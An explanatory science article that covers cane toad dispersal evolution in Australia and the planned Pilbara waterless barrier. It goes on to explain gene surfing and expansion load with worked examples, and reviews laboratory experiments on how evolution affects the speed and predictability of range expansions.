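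In toads of Queensland ancestry, the ability to kill bacteria fell as the number of worms rose. Front toads therefore seem to have an immune system that uses fewer resources in ordinary times but can still respond to a serious infection, which does not fit the simple claim that they have given up immunity for speed. All the toads came from only 12 clutches of eggs, so some of the differences between regions may be differences between families.

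### The drier west and the slow south

According to *Arid habitats intensify sexual conflict in invasive cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, a toad must rehydrate every few nights, in water or on moist soil. Toads in the drier west might therefore travel further simply because water sources are further apart.

The radio-tracking data partly address this objection, because many of them come from one place. Of the 650 toads, 286 lived on the Adelaide River floodplain near Darwin, where researchers tracked toads in ten periods, from the months after the first arrivals until nine years later. They made up ten of the 13 groups in the north-western analysis, which found that toads moved farther where they had arrived more recently. Because these ten groups lived in the same place, differences in habitat between regions cannot explain that trend. Toads became more numerous after the front arrived, however,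 and crowding could affect how they move. The breeding experiments control for crowding and food supply, because researchers raised the offspring of front and core toads in the same conditions. Neither kind of evidence is enough alone, but together they make a strong case that toads in the north-west evolved to disperse faster.

The southern front is harder to reconcile with sorting. The toads there also had empty land ahead of them, so sorting should have occurred, yet the front hasn't accelerated. Toads near the front in eastern Australia also travel no further than those in older populations. Shine and colleagues attribute this to the climate, because cold nights limit how far the toads can move. They cite evidence that the New South Wales front advanced faster in unusually warm decades.

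Temperature is a plausible explanation, but it does not show whether southern toads have evolved. A slow front may also sort toads poorly, because ordinary toads can almost keep up if it advances by only a few kilometres a year. One useful test would be to raise the offspring of southern front toads and Queensland toads together in warm conditions. If the southern offspring travelled further, it would mean cold had hidden a genetic change. If they did not, it would mean a spreading population can fail to evolve greater dispersal even with empty land ahead.

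Australia's cane toads came from Hawai'i, where the toads remain sedentary after about 80 years. Each island has limited room, and patchy moisture makes long journeys risky. This supports the idea that continuous expansion over open country, rather than introduction alone, produced the fast Australian toads.

### Large toads on Ishigaki

Cane toads' behaviour can change without a long range expansion. *Behavioural divergence during biological invasions* reports that toads on two Hawaiian islands now differ in how readily they explore and take risks, although toads from dry and wet sites on the same island do not.

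In April 2026, researchers reported that cane toads on the Japanese island of Ishigaki are unusually large. According to Gazeta.Ru, they average 190 g, about 40% more than the average of about 135 g in Australia, and also differ in body shape. Gazeta.Ru says the researchers have not established the cause but suggest the island's humid climate, year-round rain and lack of predators as possible explanations.

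These results do not yet show evolution. The team measured 80 wild adults, according to AcademicJobs' *The Rapid Evolution of Cane Toads on Ishigaki Island*, so the toads may be large because they eat well and can feed all year. The Australian average also depends on where researchers collect toads. Males averaged 146 g and females 168 g at the sites described in *Arid habitats intensify sexual conflict*. To learn whether the island toads are genetically larger, researchers would need to raise young from Ishigaki and Australia together.

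### Stopping toads before the Pilbara

The Pilbara, a dry region of Western Australia, is next on the toads' route. Scientific Frontline's *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* (2025) cites predictions from Curtin University that the toads will arrive within 10 to 20 years, could colonise up to 75% of the region within three decades, and would put 25 native species at risk of serious decline. Many native predators die when they eat the toxic toads.

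The Great Sandy Desert comes close to the Indian Ocean between the tropical Kimberley and the Pilbara. According to Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026), the only water there is artificial. Cattle stations supply it, and the toads use it to survive the dry season. The proposed barrier would keep toads from that water while still letting cattle drink. The Conversation's *What is a waterless barrier and how could it slow cane toads?* explains that a 60 cm fence is enough to keep toads out of a dam, and that many tanks are already out of their reach.

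In November 2026, the barrier received funding from Rio Tinto and its joint venture partners, who will spend A$28 million over five years, according to finanzen.at's *Rio Tinto backs $20 million effort to stop Pilbara cane toads* (2026). The project will modify or contain 685 water points on six cattle stations across 7,500 square kilometres. UA.News' *Western Australia to begin creating a waterless barrier against cane toads* reports that work will start in 2027 and take two to five years, and that the toad front is about 100 km from Broome. At 50 km a year, the toads would reach Broome in about two years, possibly before workers finish the barrier south of the town.

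WA Government's *Bold bid to stop southward advance of cane toads to the Pilbara* describes the barrier as 150 km long, so its area implies an average width of about 50 km. This matches the width that an article in The Conversation cites as enough to stop toads. The article estimates that a toad can travel 20–30 km in a wet season in hot, humid conditions, so it could not cross the barrier before the dry season, when it would have no water. But the toads that reach the barrier will descend from the fastest in Australia, and one that travelled 70% further than the upper estimate could cross that width in one season.

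BHP, another mining company, helps to fund the research, and its *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025) reports modelling that gives the barrier a more than 99% chance of stopping the toads. The barrier will need to work even when parts of it fail. If each of the 685 water points had a 1% chance per year of leaking or losing its fence, an average of about seven would fail each year, and the chance that none failed would be about one in a thousand. A single failure deep in the zone matters little if toads cannot reach it, but several in a line would give them a route across.

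Evolution could make the barrier more effective over time, because fast dispersers lose their advantage once a front stops. Near Darwin, toads' paths became less straight and females' legs became shorter within a few years of the front's arrival. If the barrier holds at first, the toads behind it will probably become less likely to cross, so the risk of a crossing is highest in the early years.

Biologists have proposed speeding up this change by releasing slower toads from the range core on the near side of the barrier before the front arrives. The core toads would fill the land and breed with the front toads as they arrived. Suppose core toads travel 20 m a day and front toads 200 m, the whole difference is inherited, and the effects of the genes add up. If core toads outnumbered front toads nine to one and all mated at random, the next generation would average 38 m a day.

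The plan works only with a barrier. On open land, the released toads would start to spread, and sorting would favour the fastest of them. The plan would also bring toads to new areas early, so native predators there would start dying sooner. Because core females breed more often, the land beside the barrier might also hold more toads, though each would be less likely to cross it. The front is already close to Broome, so the releases would have to happen within a couple of years to be useful.

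## Gene surfing and expansion load at the edge of a spreading population

The toads that reach the Pilbara barrier will carry the dispersal genes that sorting has concentrated at the front, along with many other genes that were there by luck. The descendants of a few pioneers settle most of an introduced range, so a variant those pioneers happened to carry can become common over a large area even if it does nothing useful. Biologists call this gene surfing. It works as follows:

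1. A few individuals reach an empty patch, carrying a small, random sample of the variants in the patch they left.
2. They have little competition, so their descendants soon fill the patch.
3. Later arrivals find it crowded and leave few offspring there.
4. The next patch receives its founders from this one, and the sampling happens again.

If founding events continue long enough, a variant that has no effect on survival or reproduction becomes universal at the front with a probability equal to its starting frequency. Of 10,000 such variants that each have a frequency of 5% in the range core, about 500 will become universal at the front and the rest will disappear from it.

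The third step can fail when new patches fill slowly. In the simulations in *The influence of explicit local dynamics on range expansions*, other migrants then establish themselves before a patch is full, so the patch keeps several variants.

### The cost of repeated founding

A single founding by N individuals leaves a share 1 − 1/(2N) of the heterozygosity, so after t foundings in a row

H<sub>t</sub> = H<sub>0</sub> × (1 − 1/(2N))<sup>t</sup>

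After 20 foundings by ten individuals each, 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%, of the original genetic diversity remains. With 50 founders each time, 82% remains, and with five, only 12%. A single founding group that grows quickly goes through only a brief bottleneck, but a spreading front goes through a new one at every patch. The formula assumes that nobody joins the founders later, so it overstates the loss where migrants keep arriving from behind the front.

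Introduced animals show the expected decline in genetic diversity. *Fine-Scale Genetic Structure Arises during Range Expansion of an Invasive Gecko* compared 43 populations and found less diversity in recently colonised places. Near the leading edge, geckos less than 100 m apart could belong to genetically distinct groups. Hagan and colleagues found that diversity across the genome of Australia's Asian honeybees was 10% lower at the southern edge than in the centre. Diversity at the sex-determining gene was 34% lower there, though that estimate comes from only 32 drones.

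### Telling surfing from selection

A biologist comparing genomes from the core and the front would find that 500 variants had gone from rare to universal, a pattern that strong selection also produces. Peischl, Dupanloup and colleagues (2013) warn in *On the accumulation of deleterious mutations during range expansions* that surfing can mimic adaptation to a new environment.

The best way to tell selection from chance is to compare a second, independent route of spread. Chance would make only about 25 of the 10,000 variants universal on both routes (10,000 × 0.05²), so several hundred shared ones would point to selection. Where there is only one route, researchers can simulate the spread without selection and see whether the real genomes contain more extreme changes than the simulation produces, as Calfee and colleagues did for Africanized bees. The comparison can miss selection that favours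 different variants on the two routes, and the simulation can mislead if it assumes the wrong number of founders for each patch.

### Sectors on a plate

Gene surfing can be seen in colonies of microbes. Researchers mix strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that glow in different colours and place a drop on a hard agar plate. The cells cannot swim, so the colony spreads as dividing cells push their neighbours outwards. Cells left behind stop dividing once they are crowded and stay where they are, so the colony preserves a record of which strain held each part of the edge, as *Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions* explains.

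The colours are mixed where the drop landed. Further out, the colony is divided into single-colour sectors, because only the few cells at the very edge contribute to later growth. The boundaries between sectors wander, and when two meet, they cut off the sector between them, so the sectors become fewer and wider. Baker's yeast also forms sectors.

Position alone can determine which strain becomes more common. In an experiment reported in *How Obstacles Perturb Population Fronts and Alter Their Genetic Structure*, the sectors that ran straight into an obstacle ended there, while the two that grazed its sides spread into the space behind it, so their strains became more common. Surfing matters even in colonies so large that drift would be almost absent if the cells were well mixed, according to *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave of a range expansion* (2011).

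### Why harmful mutations accumulate at a front

Harmful mutations can also surf, and they are far more common than useful ones. Expansion load is the loss of fitness that results when harmful mutations build up during a range expansion.

Peischl and colleagues worked out how much a front weakens selection. In their model, each patch holds K individuals when full, and a share m/2 of them founds the next patch. The founders' descendants multiply at rate r until the patch is full, which takes ln(2/m)/r generations. Selection has only those generations to act before the next founding reshuffles the variants by chance. A mutation that changes fitness by s therefore behaves like a weaker mutation in a settled population of K individuals, with the effect

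s<sub>e</sub> = s × m ln(2/m) / (2r)

If K is 100, m is 0.1 and r is 1, then each patch starts with five individuals, selection acts for three generations, and s<sub>e</sub> is only 15% of s. For this example, the table shows the results of the standard formula for the fate of a new mutation that raises or lowers fitness by 1%. A mutation with no effect has a value of 1.

| | Harmful mutation: relative chance of becoming universal | Beneficial mutation: relative chance | Harmful mutations per beneficial one that become universal, if 90% of new ones are harmful |
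|---|---|---|---|
| Moving front | 0.73 | 1.33 | 5 |
| Settled population of 100 | 0.08 | 4.03 | 0.17 |

The settled population therefore improves while the front deteriorates. In simulations by Peischl and colleagues, which also assumed that 90% of the mutations affecting fitness were harmful, average fitness likewise fell steadily at the front and rose in the core. In places colonised 300 generations after the expansion began, more than half of the harmful load came from mutations that had arisen at the front. Part of the load lasted for thousands of generations after the expansion ended.

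Very harmful mutations do not surf, because selection removes them even at a front. Mutations with tiny effects surf easily but do little damage. Fitness fell fastest in the simulations when each mutation reduced it by 1% to 5%. More migration between patches slowed the decline but did not stop it unless patches were large and mutations fairly harmful.

The models disagree about fronts that are many patches wide. In *Life at the front of an expanding population* (2008), a harmful mutation can permanently take over a one-dimensional front but not a front on a surface, where the sector carrying it advances more slowly than its neighbours and they eventually close in front of it. Peischl and colleagues found that average fitness fell about as fast on a surface as along a line, though populations on a surface recovered faster once the front had passed. Both results can hold if mutations are so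 frequent that every sector picks up harmful ones, because then no healthy neighbour is left to overtake a slow sector.

Gene surfing and expansion load depend on there being few individuals at the front. De Oliveira Madeira, Ortgiese and Penington (2026) prove in *Can deleterious mutations surf deterministic population waves?* that harmful mutations cannot surf in an asexual population so large that chance plays no part. Harmful mutations still occur at such a front, but only in recent descendants of mutation-free individuals. If 1% of births add a mutation that lowers fitness by 2%, selection removes mutations as fast as births add them when about 61% of individuals carry none.

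### Pulled and pushed fronts

The strength of drift also depends on which individuals produce the advance. In a pulled front, individuals reproduce fastest where the population is sparsest, so the few at the tip determine the front's speed, given by v = 2√(rD), and become the ancestors of nearly everyone in the territory ahead. In a pushed front, individuals at the tip do poorly because of an Allee effect, such as trouble finding mates, and the advance comes from growth in the denser population behind them.

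The 2026 paper builds on a model in which each individual's growth rate is r(1 + BU)(1 − U). U is the local density as a share of its maximum, and B measures how much individuals benefit from company. Leaving out mutation, the predicted speed is

- 2√(rD) if B is 2 or less
- (B + 2)√(rD/(2B)) if B is more than 2

With B between 1 and 2, growth per individual peaks at an intermediate density but the front is still pulled, so an Allee effect has to be fairly strong to produce a pushed front. With B at 8, growth per individual is 2.5 times as fast at 44% of the maximum density as it is at very low density, and the front moves 25% faster than growth at the tip alone would drive it.

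Pushed fronts keep more genetic variation because more individuals contribute descendants to the land ahead. Allee effects also make the smallest founding groups fail. If groups of ten die out and only groups of 50 succeed, 20 foundings in a row leave 82% of the heterozygosity, compared with 36% if groups of ten had succeeded. Both neutral and harmful variants should therefore surf less often, and Peischl and colleagues list Allee effects among the factors that could reduce expansion load. But according to Haubrock and colleagues, Allee effects in patchy landscapes can also stop a front even though suitable habitat lies beyond it.

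### Bacteria that slowed down

The most direct test of expansion load also used bacteria on plates. In *Dissection of the mutation accumulation process during bacterial range expansions*, Bosshard, Peischl and colleagues (2020) followed ten lines of *E. coli*, all with an unusually high mutation rate, for 39 days (about 1,650 generations). They measured each colony's radius after every three days of growth and sequenced the bacteria at intervals.

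The lines gained an average of 3.1 mutations a day, at an almost constant rate. Colony radius shrank by an average of 95 micrometres per day of the experiment (95% confidence interval 62 to 129), and all ten lines ended with smaller colonies. Colonies kept their size for the first 12 days, shrank significantly between days 12 and 21, and then changed less clearly.

The types of mutation suggest why. In the first period, protein-altering mutations were 1.48 times as common, relative to silent ones, as expected by chance, which indicates that selection favoured some of them. By the last period the ratio was 0.99. Bosshard and colleagues infer that beneficial mutations offset the harmful ones at first and then ran short. The experiment shows that load can slow an expansion, but not how soon it would do so in nature, because most organisms mutate more slowly than these lines and an annual weed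 would need 1,650 years to go through as many generations.

### Load after the last ice age

Researchers have therefore looked for expansion load mainly in species that spread thousands of years ago. *Arabidopsis lyrata*, a small perennial plant, spread across North America from two refuges after the glaciers began to retreat about 20,000 years ago. *Recent speciation associated with range expansion and a shift to self-fertilization* reports that the number of probably harmful variants rose gradually along one route, from the Driftless Area to the Great Lakes.

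Many populations at the range edges fertilise themselves, which also raises the load, so the effects of self-fertilisation and expansion are easy to confuse. *The Demographic History of Populations and Genomic Imprinting* separates them by comparing populations that still breed with other plants. Those at the edge had a higher load than those in the core, and self-fertilising populations had the highest. A descendant species, *A. arenicola*, then spread a long way north-east without gaining more load, perhaps because inbreeding purged some harmful variants. But *Purging due to self-fertilization does not prevent accumulation of expansion load* simulated a spread across 50 patches, and load built up despite purging.

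Crossing experiments measure the damage from harmful variants directly, whereas counts of those variants rely on predictions of what each one does. If crosses between two populations produce offspring that outperform those from crosses within one population, each population has probably fixed harmful variants that the other lacks. *The legacy of past climate warming* reports that this advantage increased almost fivefold with latitude from the old southern edge of a plant's range into the areas it colonised later. In *Shift in ecological strategy helps marginal populations of shepherd's purse*, Orsucci, Milesi and colleagues (2020) found that plants from the colonisation front had lower fitness than plants from the core.

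In coho salmon, the effect of expansion on load depends on how researchers count harmful variants. Surfing makes some of these variants universal and eliminates others, so the total per fish may hardly change, but more of them occur in two copies, where recessive variants do their damage. *Demographic history shaped geographical patterns of deleterious mutation load* found that the load in two copies rose with distance from the salmon's probable refuge, while the total load did not change significantly. Distance explained only 13% of the variation in the two-copy load.

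The human evidence is more disputed. Peischl and colleagues compared the genes of 17 people from African populations and 25 from elsewhere. Among variants found in only one of the two groups, software classed 21% as harmful in the African group and more than 27% in the other. At sites where mammals rarely differ, and where mutations are therefore usually harmful, heterozygosity was 9.7% lower than at neutral sites in African populations but only 4.3% lower elsewhere. This suggests that selection was weaker during the expansion out of Africa. A simulated expansion in which each harmful mutation reduced fitness by 0.2% gave similar figures, 10.7% and 4.7%. They had tuned the simulation partly to the African figure, so only the non-African figure tests it independently.

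De Oliveira Madeira and colleagues cite two later analyses with contrary results. One concluded that the human mutation load is insensitive to recent population history, and the other found no evidence that selection had removed harmful mutations less effectively in Europeans than in Africans. As in the salmon, part of the disagreement probably comes from how load is measured. The share of variants that are harmful can rise while the number each person carries stays the same, and none of these figures measures anyone's health.

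### Has load slowed a real invasion?

The honeybees in Australia are the closest case. Hagan and colleagues estimated that 35% of the fertilised eggs in six colonies at or near the edge became males that cannot contribute to the colony, compared with 16% in other colonies. That is only six colonies, though, and distance from the centre explained only 9% of the variation among all 74. In simulations, bees spread further in 20 generations when matching sex genes did them no harm. The real population has advanced by about 7 km a year in each direction, but there is no population free of this harm to compare it with, so the slowing is inferred from the simulations. The cause is also unusual, because it is a shortage of sex-gene versions. Nobody has yet tested whether the bees have accumulated harmful mutations.

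There is little other evidence, partly because genomic studies of invaders seldom measure fitness, as Kołodziejczyk and colleagues point out. Peischl and colleagues mention that several invasive species have collapsed without a clear explanation and propose expansion load as a possible cause. Nobody has shown that it was the cause, and disease or running out of food could also make a population collapse.

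Most invasions may be too young to show much expansion load. Suppose that in the earlier example each egg or sperm carries an average of 0.1 new harmful mutations and a ninth as many beneficial ones. After 100 generations, about seven harmful mutations and one or two beneficial ones would have spread to every individual at the front, and fitness would have fallen by about 11%. How much this slows the front depends on how fast the species breeds. With 2.7 surviving offspring per individual (r = 1), the front would slow by only 6%. With 1.2 surviving offspring, it would slow by about 40%, because the same loss of fitness removes most of the species' growth. Slow breeders are therefore the best place to look for expansion load in a recent invasion.

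The evolution of greater dispersal can offset losses of this size, because speed rises in proportion to the distance that individuals move. The fast breeder would recover its speed by moving 6% further, and the slow breeder by moving about 66% further. Cane toads at the north-western front move about ten times as far as those in the core. But strict sorting also strengthens drift, because it leaves few parents at the front. Which process has the larger effect can differ between expansions, even in the same species.

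Gene flow from the core reduces both expansion load and dispersal at the front. If every individual at the front had two copies of a harmful recessive variant, and one in ten parents came from the core and lacked it, the share of young with two copies would fall from 100% to 81% in one generation. If those core parents were toads that moved 20 m a night, the front toads moved 200 m, and the difference were entirely inherited, the average among the young would fall to 182 m. A little gene flow therefore probably helps a front that suffers from load, but a lot would slow a front that spreads fast because of spatial sorting.

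Gene flow reaches some fronts much more easily than others. *Combined Evidence Reveals the Origin of a Rapid Range Expansion* reports that one migratory species kept its diversity while spreading fast. This may be because migratory animals can keep mixing between core and edge. The Asian honeybees in Australia have no diverse core to draw on, since the whole population has only seven versions of the sex gene. Hagan and colleagues expect another accidental introduction to bring new versions and speed up the spread, so it is worth keeping out more of these bees even though the species is already established.

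## Laboratory experiments on the speed and predictability of spread

Researchers cannot repeat the honeybees' spread through Australia without the shortage of sex-gene versions, but in the laboratory they can start dozens of invasions from one stock and prevent evolution in some of them. If the evolving populations spread further than the others, evolution is the most likely reason.

### How to stop a population from evolving

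Most of these experiments use a row of small containers of food joined by holes or tubes. In each generation, the animals breed and grow up with the connections blocked. The researchers then open the connections for two hours to a day, count the animals in each container, and record how far the population has spread.

The control rows have to match the others in everything except evolution. One method is shuffling. After the animals in a row disperse, researchers pool them and put them back at random, keeping the number in each container the same. Suppose a row holds 400 beetles and four of them reach the furthest container. In a normal row, those four breed there and pass on any genes that helped them get that far. In a shuffled row, the furthest container still gets four beetles, but they could be any of the 400. Each of the original four has only a 1% chance of being put back there.

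In the other method, replacement, researchers swap each generation for the same number of individuals from the original stock. A shuffled population can still adapt to its food, because the animals that breed best leave the most offspring in the row as a whole. Replacement prevents this adaptation too. Researchers can therefore use shuffling to test whether it matters where in the row genes end up, and replacement to test the effect of evolution as a whole.

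Neither method separates spatial sorting from gene surfing, because both bring a fresh random sample of genes to the front every generation. Shuffling also splits up siblings, which would otherwise often mate with each other in the small groups at the front.

### Beetles on familiar food

In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller released 50 bean beetles (*Callosobruchus maculatus*), which breed on black-eyed peas, into each of nine normal rows and nine shuffled ones. After ten generations, the normal populations had spread 8.9% further because their beetles dispersed further. When the researchers raised descendants of the front beetles in the same conditions, females from normal rows travelled further on average than females from shuffled rows. Males from the two groups travelled similar distances on average, but the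 normal rows produced more males that went exceptionally far. The number of offspring per female did not differ between the groups.

An experiment with the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, gave a similar result. *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions* (Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne, 2017) compared 28 normal rows with 29 shuffled ones, using the wheat flour on which the beetles normally live. Over eight generations the normal populations spread 6% faster (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 11.6%).

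In containers that held few other beetles, dispersal among descendants of beetles from the normal fronts was 92% higher than among descendants from the core of the same rows and 35% higher than among beetles from shuffled rows. The confidence interval for the 35% difference just includes zero. In crowded containers, the groups dispersed about equally. However, the front beetles' growth rate was 9.9% lower than that of the shuffled beetles.

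The gain in speed was small partly because lower growth offset some of the effect of higher dispersal. By the formula v = 2√(rD), a 10% lower growth rate slows a front by about 5%, so dispersal had to rise enough to offset that before there was any gain. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues put their trait measurements into the formula and got a maximum gain of 13%. The observed gain should be lower, because they measured the traits at the end, when the groups had probably diverged most.

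Flour beetles may also evolve lower dispersal more easily than higher dispersal. *Genetic architecture of dispersal behaviour in the post-harvest pest and model organism* describes experiments in which researchers selected some lines for high dispersal and others for low. The lines diverged greatly within two generations, but most of the difference came from the low-dispersal lines.

### Beetles on a food they had to adapt to

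Many invaders meet unfamiliar food or weather as they spread. In *Rapid adaptive evolution in novel environments acts as an architect*, Szűcs, Vahsen and colleagues (2017) therefore gave flour beetles a medium made almost entirely of corn flour, on which the stock could barely maintain its numbers at first. They let 35 populations evolve and replaced the beetles in 39 others with beetles from the stock each generation.

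After six generations, the evolving populations were nearly three times as large as the others and had spread 46% faster (confidence interval 32% to 62%). Their growth rates had more than doubled. Beetles from the front dispersed 12% more than beetles from the stock, but the confidence interval ran from −22% to 62%, so the experiment did not show that dispersal had changed.

Szűcs and colleagues used the same formula to divide the gain between growth and dispersal. From the measured traits, it predicted a 39% increase in speed, of which they attributed 29 points to growth and at most 10 to dispersal. The split depends on which change comes first in the calculation, since dispersal alone would have raised speed by only about 8% (1.29 × 1.08 is about 1.39). In either order, adaptation to the food accounted for most of the gain.

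Faster population growth sped up the spread so much partly because the beetle population was growing slowly to begin with. Adaptation raised the growth rate, r, by 0.44, and the predicted 29% gain in speed implies that r started at about 0.66. The same increase in r would speed up the spread of a population with an r of 2 by only about 10%.

The formula also leaves out an effect of crowding. Beetles left crowded containers more readily, and the evolving populations were more than twice as dense in the first container. Szűcs and colleagues suggest that crowding behind the front helped push it forward, which could explain why the observed gain exceeded the predicted one.

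### Thale cress and gaps in the habitat

Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, tested thale cress, a plant that almost always fertilises itself, so its offspring are nearly copies of the parent. They set up 80 rows of pots and sowed three seeds of each of 14 genotypes in the first pot of each row. Some rows were continuous, and others had gaps of about 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance that seeds travel. In half of the rows, they replaced the new seedlings every generation with random plants from the original 14 genotypes. They later discarded four rows because of contamination.

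After six generations, evolving populations in the continuous rows had gone 11% further than populations that could not evolve, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.060). In the rows with the widest gaps, they had gone three times as far. The populations that could not evolve slowed down as the gaps widened from 4 to 12 times the average distance, but the evolving ones did not.

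The genetic makeup of the front had changed about as much in the continuous rows as in the broken ones, so the same amount of evolution had very different effects on speed. The reason may be that a small gain in dispersal matters most where only the rarest seeds reach new ground. In a simplified model, the number of seeds falls off exponentially with distance. If plants evolve to throw their seeds 20% further on average, the share that travels beyond the original average distance rises from 37% to 43%, but the share that travels beyond 12 times that distance rises more than sevenfold, from 6 to 45 seeds per million.

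The plants at the front were taller where the gaps were wider, which fits this explanation, but the trend in dispersal itself was weaker (P = 0.060). Competitive ability also rose, by about the same amount in every kind of row. Williams and colleagues argue that it helped more in rows with gaps, because a pot usually has to fill up before it produces enough seeds for one to cross a gap. Plants that set more seed when crowded then have an advantage at the front.

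This result contrasts with the models that Phillips and Perkins cited, in which patchy habitat weakens selection for dispersal. Seeds that fell in the gaps were lost in this experiment too, but only seeds that crossed a gap could colonize new pots, and during a spread this advantage for dispersers seems to have outweighed the losses.

### Swimming cells

In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks during experimental range expansions*, Fronhofer and Altermatt (2015) studied *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled freshwater organism that swims and eats bacteria. In each of six replicates, they opened a tube between two vials for four hours, moved the cells that had crossed to a new pair of vials, and let them multiply. They repeated this for 12 rounds over 24 days, more than 100 times the cells' doubling time. For comparison, they kept six populations in vials with the tube closed.

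The share of front cells that crossed rose from under 1% to about 20%, and the cells swam 30% faster than at the start. After two days (about ten doublings) in identical fresh conditions, they were still 8% faster, so roughly a quarter of the gain in swimming speed seems to have been genetic. The experiment cannot show how much faster a front would move, because the researchers advanced it by one vial per round regardless of how many cells crossed.

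| Organism and setting | Evolving and control populations | Generations | Control | Spread of the evolving populations | Variation among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thale cress, continuous rows | 10 and 10 at the start | 6 | Replacement | 11% further (P = 0.060) | Lower, relative to the mean |
| Thale cress, widest gaps | 10 and 10 at the start | 6 | Replacement | 3 times as far | Lower, relative to the mean |
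| Bean beetle | 9 and 9 | 10 | Shuffling | 8.9% further | Variance 41 times as large |
| Flour beetle, usual food | 28 and 29 | 8 | Shuffling | 6% faster | Variance almost twice as large |
| Flour beetle, new food | 35 and 39 | 6 | Replacement | 46% faster | No test |
| *Tetrahymena* | 6 and 6 | More than 100 doubling times | No dispersal | No measure of distance | No test |

### Why evolution can make spread harder to predict

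Evolution had a larger effect on how much the bean beetle populations varied in speed of spread than on their average speed. Most normal populations were faster than most shuffled ones, but the two slowest of all 18 were normal. The variance in speed was 41 times as large among normal populations as among shuffled ones, so the standard deviation was more than six times as large.

Ochocki and Miller suggest that gene surfing caused the extra variability. Often only one or two beetles colonised the furthest dish, so chance largely determined which genes the next front inherited. Suppose that luck makes each generation's front founders faster or slower than average, with a standard deviation of one dish per generation. In a shuffled row, the next founders are a new random sample, so each deviation lasts one generation, and the variance in distance after ten generations is 10. In a normal row,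 the offspring inherit the deviation, and new deviations add to it. The first generation's deviation then affects the distance ten times, the second's nine times, and so on. The variance is 10² + 9² + … + 1², or 385, about 38 times as large.

The close match with the observed figure is a coincidence, because the calculation leaves out chance effects that are not inherited, such as few eggs hatching in one dish. These effects add the same amount of variance to both groups. If their variance per generation were 35 times that of the inherited chance effects, the ratio would fall to about two, which is what Weiss-Lehman and colleagues found in flour beetles.

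Both beetle experiments produced the pattern that surfing predicts. Dispersal rose on average in the normal bean beetle populations but fell in some of them. In the flour beetles, dispersal and growth changed by widely varying amounts and independently of each other, so some fronts had both fast dispersal and fast growth and others had neither. But neither team examined the beetles' genes. The ratio of 41 is also imprecise. With nine populations in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 180 if speeds follow a bell curve.

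Thale cress gave the opposite result, with less variation among evolving populations than among the others. Ochocki and Miller attribute this to the plants' near-clonal reproduction. Without mixing between genotypes, the fastest one is likely to take over the front in every row, so the rows become more alike. The choice of founders may also have contributed, because every thale cress row started with the same 14 genotypes in equal numbers, while the beetle rows started with random samples.

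The comparison also depends on how variability is measured. Williams and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the distance spread by its mean. In the rows with the widest gaps, the evolving populations spread three times as far as the non-evolving ones, so their standard deviation in centimetres could have been twice as large and they would still have counted as less variable.

The bean beetle result could greatly change the forecast for an invasion. Suppose a model without evolution predicts that an invader will cover 100 km in ten generations, with a standard deviation of 5 km. If evolution had the same effects as in the bean beetles, the average would be 109 km and the standard deviation about 32 km. The chance that the invader covers more than 120 km would rise from almost zero to more than one in three, but about two invasions in five would cover less than 100 km. Ochocki and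 Miller expect exact forecasts to remain unreliable, but they expect that allowing for evolution can give managers more realistic best and worst cases. The example probably exaggerates the uncertainty for most real invasions, because chance has less effect at fronts with more than a few breeding individuals.

### Growth and spread

A population can spread faster by improving either growth or dispersal, even if the other gets worse, because in the formula the speed depends only on their product, rD. Bacteria selected for fast spread evolved slower growth in one medium and faster growth in another. A trade-off between growth and dispersal therefore does not predict which of them will improve.

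*Tetrahymena* at the front became better at dispersing, but they grew more slowly than control cells on the same amount of food, probably because they caught bacteria less efficiently. Their populations still reached higher densities, whereas earlier theory had predicted lower densities at the front. Fronhofer and Altermatt explain that efficient feeders deplete the bacteria, while less efficient ones leave enough to regrow and support a larger population. This explanation applies only where the food can regrow about as fast as the population that eats it.

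It is less clear why flour beetle populations at the front grew more slowly on their usual food. Dispersing may use energy that would otherwise go into eggs, or harmful mutations may have surfed to high frequency. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues favour surfing, because fronts with higher dispersal did not have lower growth (correlation 0.08). But they compared at most 28 fronts, too few to rule out a moderate trade-off. Crossing beetles from two different fronts would be a better test, because growth should recover in the offspring if surfing slowed it, but not if dispersal did.

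On the new food, by contrast, growth was about the same at the front and in the core. If being at the front reduced growth, the effect was too small to detect beside the large gains from adapting to corn flour.

### What short, uniform rows leave out

Apart from the one with *Tetrahymena*, these experiments lasted six to ten generations, so they mainly tested selection and drift on existing variants. They may also have ended too early to detect a slow build-up of expansion load like that in the long *Escherichia coli* experiment.

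The populations also began with plenty of variation for selection to act on. Ochocki and Miller crossed ten inbred bean beetle lineages from different parts of the world to make their stock, which therefore resembles an invader with several mixed introductions. Dispersal would probably evolve more slowly in a population descended from a single colony, such as the Asian honeybee in Australia, although chance might make its speed of spread even harder to predict.

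In a row of containers, beetles can spread in only one direction, and the front is one container wide. On open land, fast groups can spread sideways ahead of slower neighbours, which should partly cancel out chance differences between parts of the front. Real invasions may therefore vary less than the beetles' spread along a row.

Dispersal is also unusually safe in the laboratory. A beetle that crawls through a hole reaches fresh food, and *Tetrahymena* cells lost nothing by swimming to the next vial. Where dispersal is more dangerous, it should evolve less. Real habitat also varies more than rows of identical containers. Haubrock and colleagues describe fronts that start as scattered colonies and later merge, and rivers and currents that carry invaders mainly in one direction. Only the thale cress experiment included a feature of this kind, gaps in the habitat, which raised the effect of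 evolution from 11% to 200%.

Every population in these experiments spread into space without established competitors, but in nature resident competitors can evolve too. Menchions and Angert (2026), in *Simulated Range Expansion Suggests Rapid Change in Biotic Resistance*, introduced a few plants of one duckweed species into populations made up of eight genotypes of another. After 14 weeks, the resident species had changed slightly but significantly, and selection had favoured its faster-growing genotypes. The experiment simulated a competitor's arrival but not its spread, so it does not show whether such changes would slow an invasion.

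A trait that is highly heritable indoors may matter little outdoors, as flowering time in thale cress did at the Estonian site in *Rapid adaptation and extinction across climates in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments*. Dispersal may be less sensitive to climate than flowering time, but nobody has repeated a whole invasion outdoors with a shuffled control.

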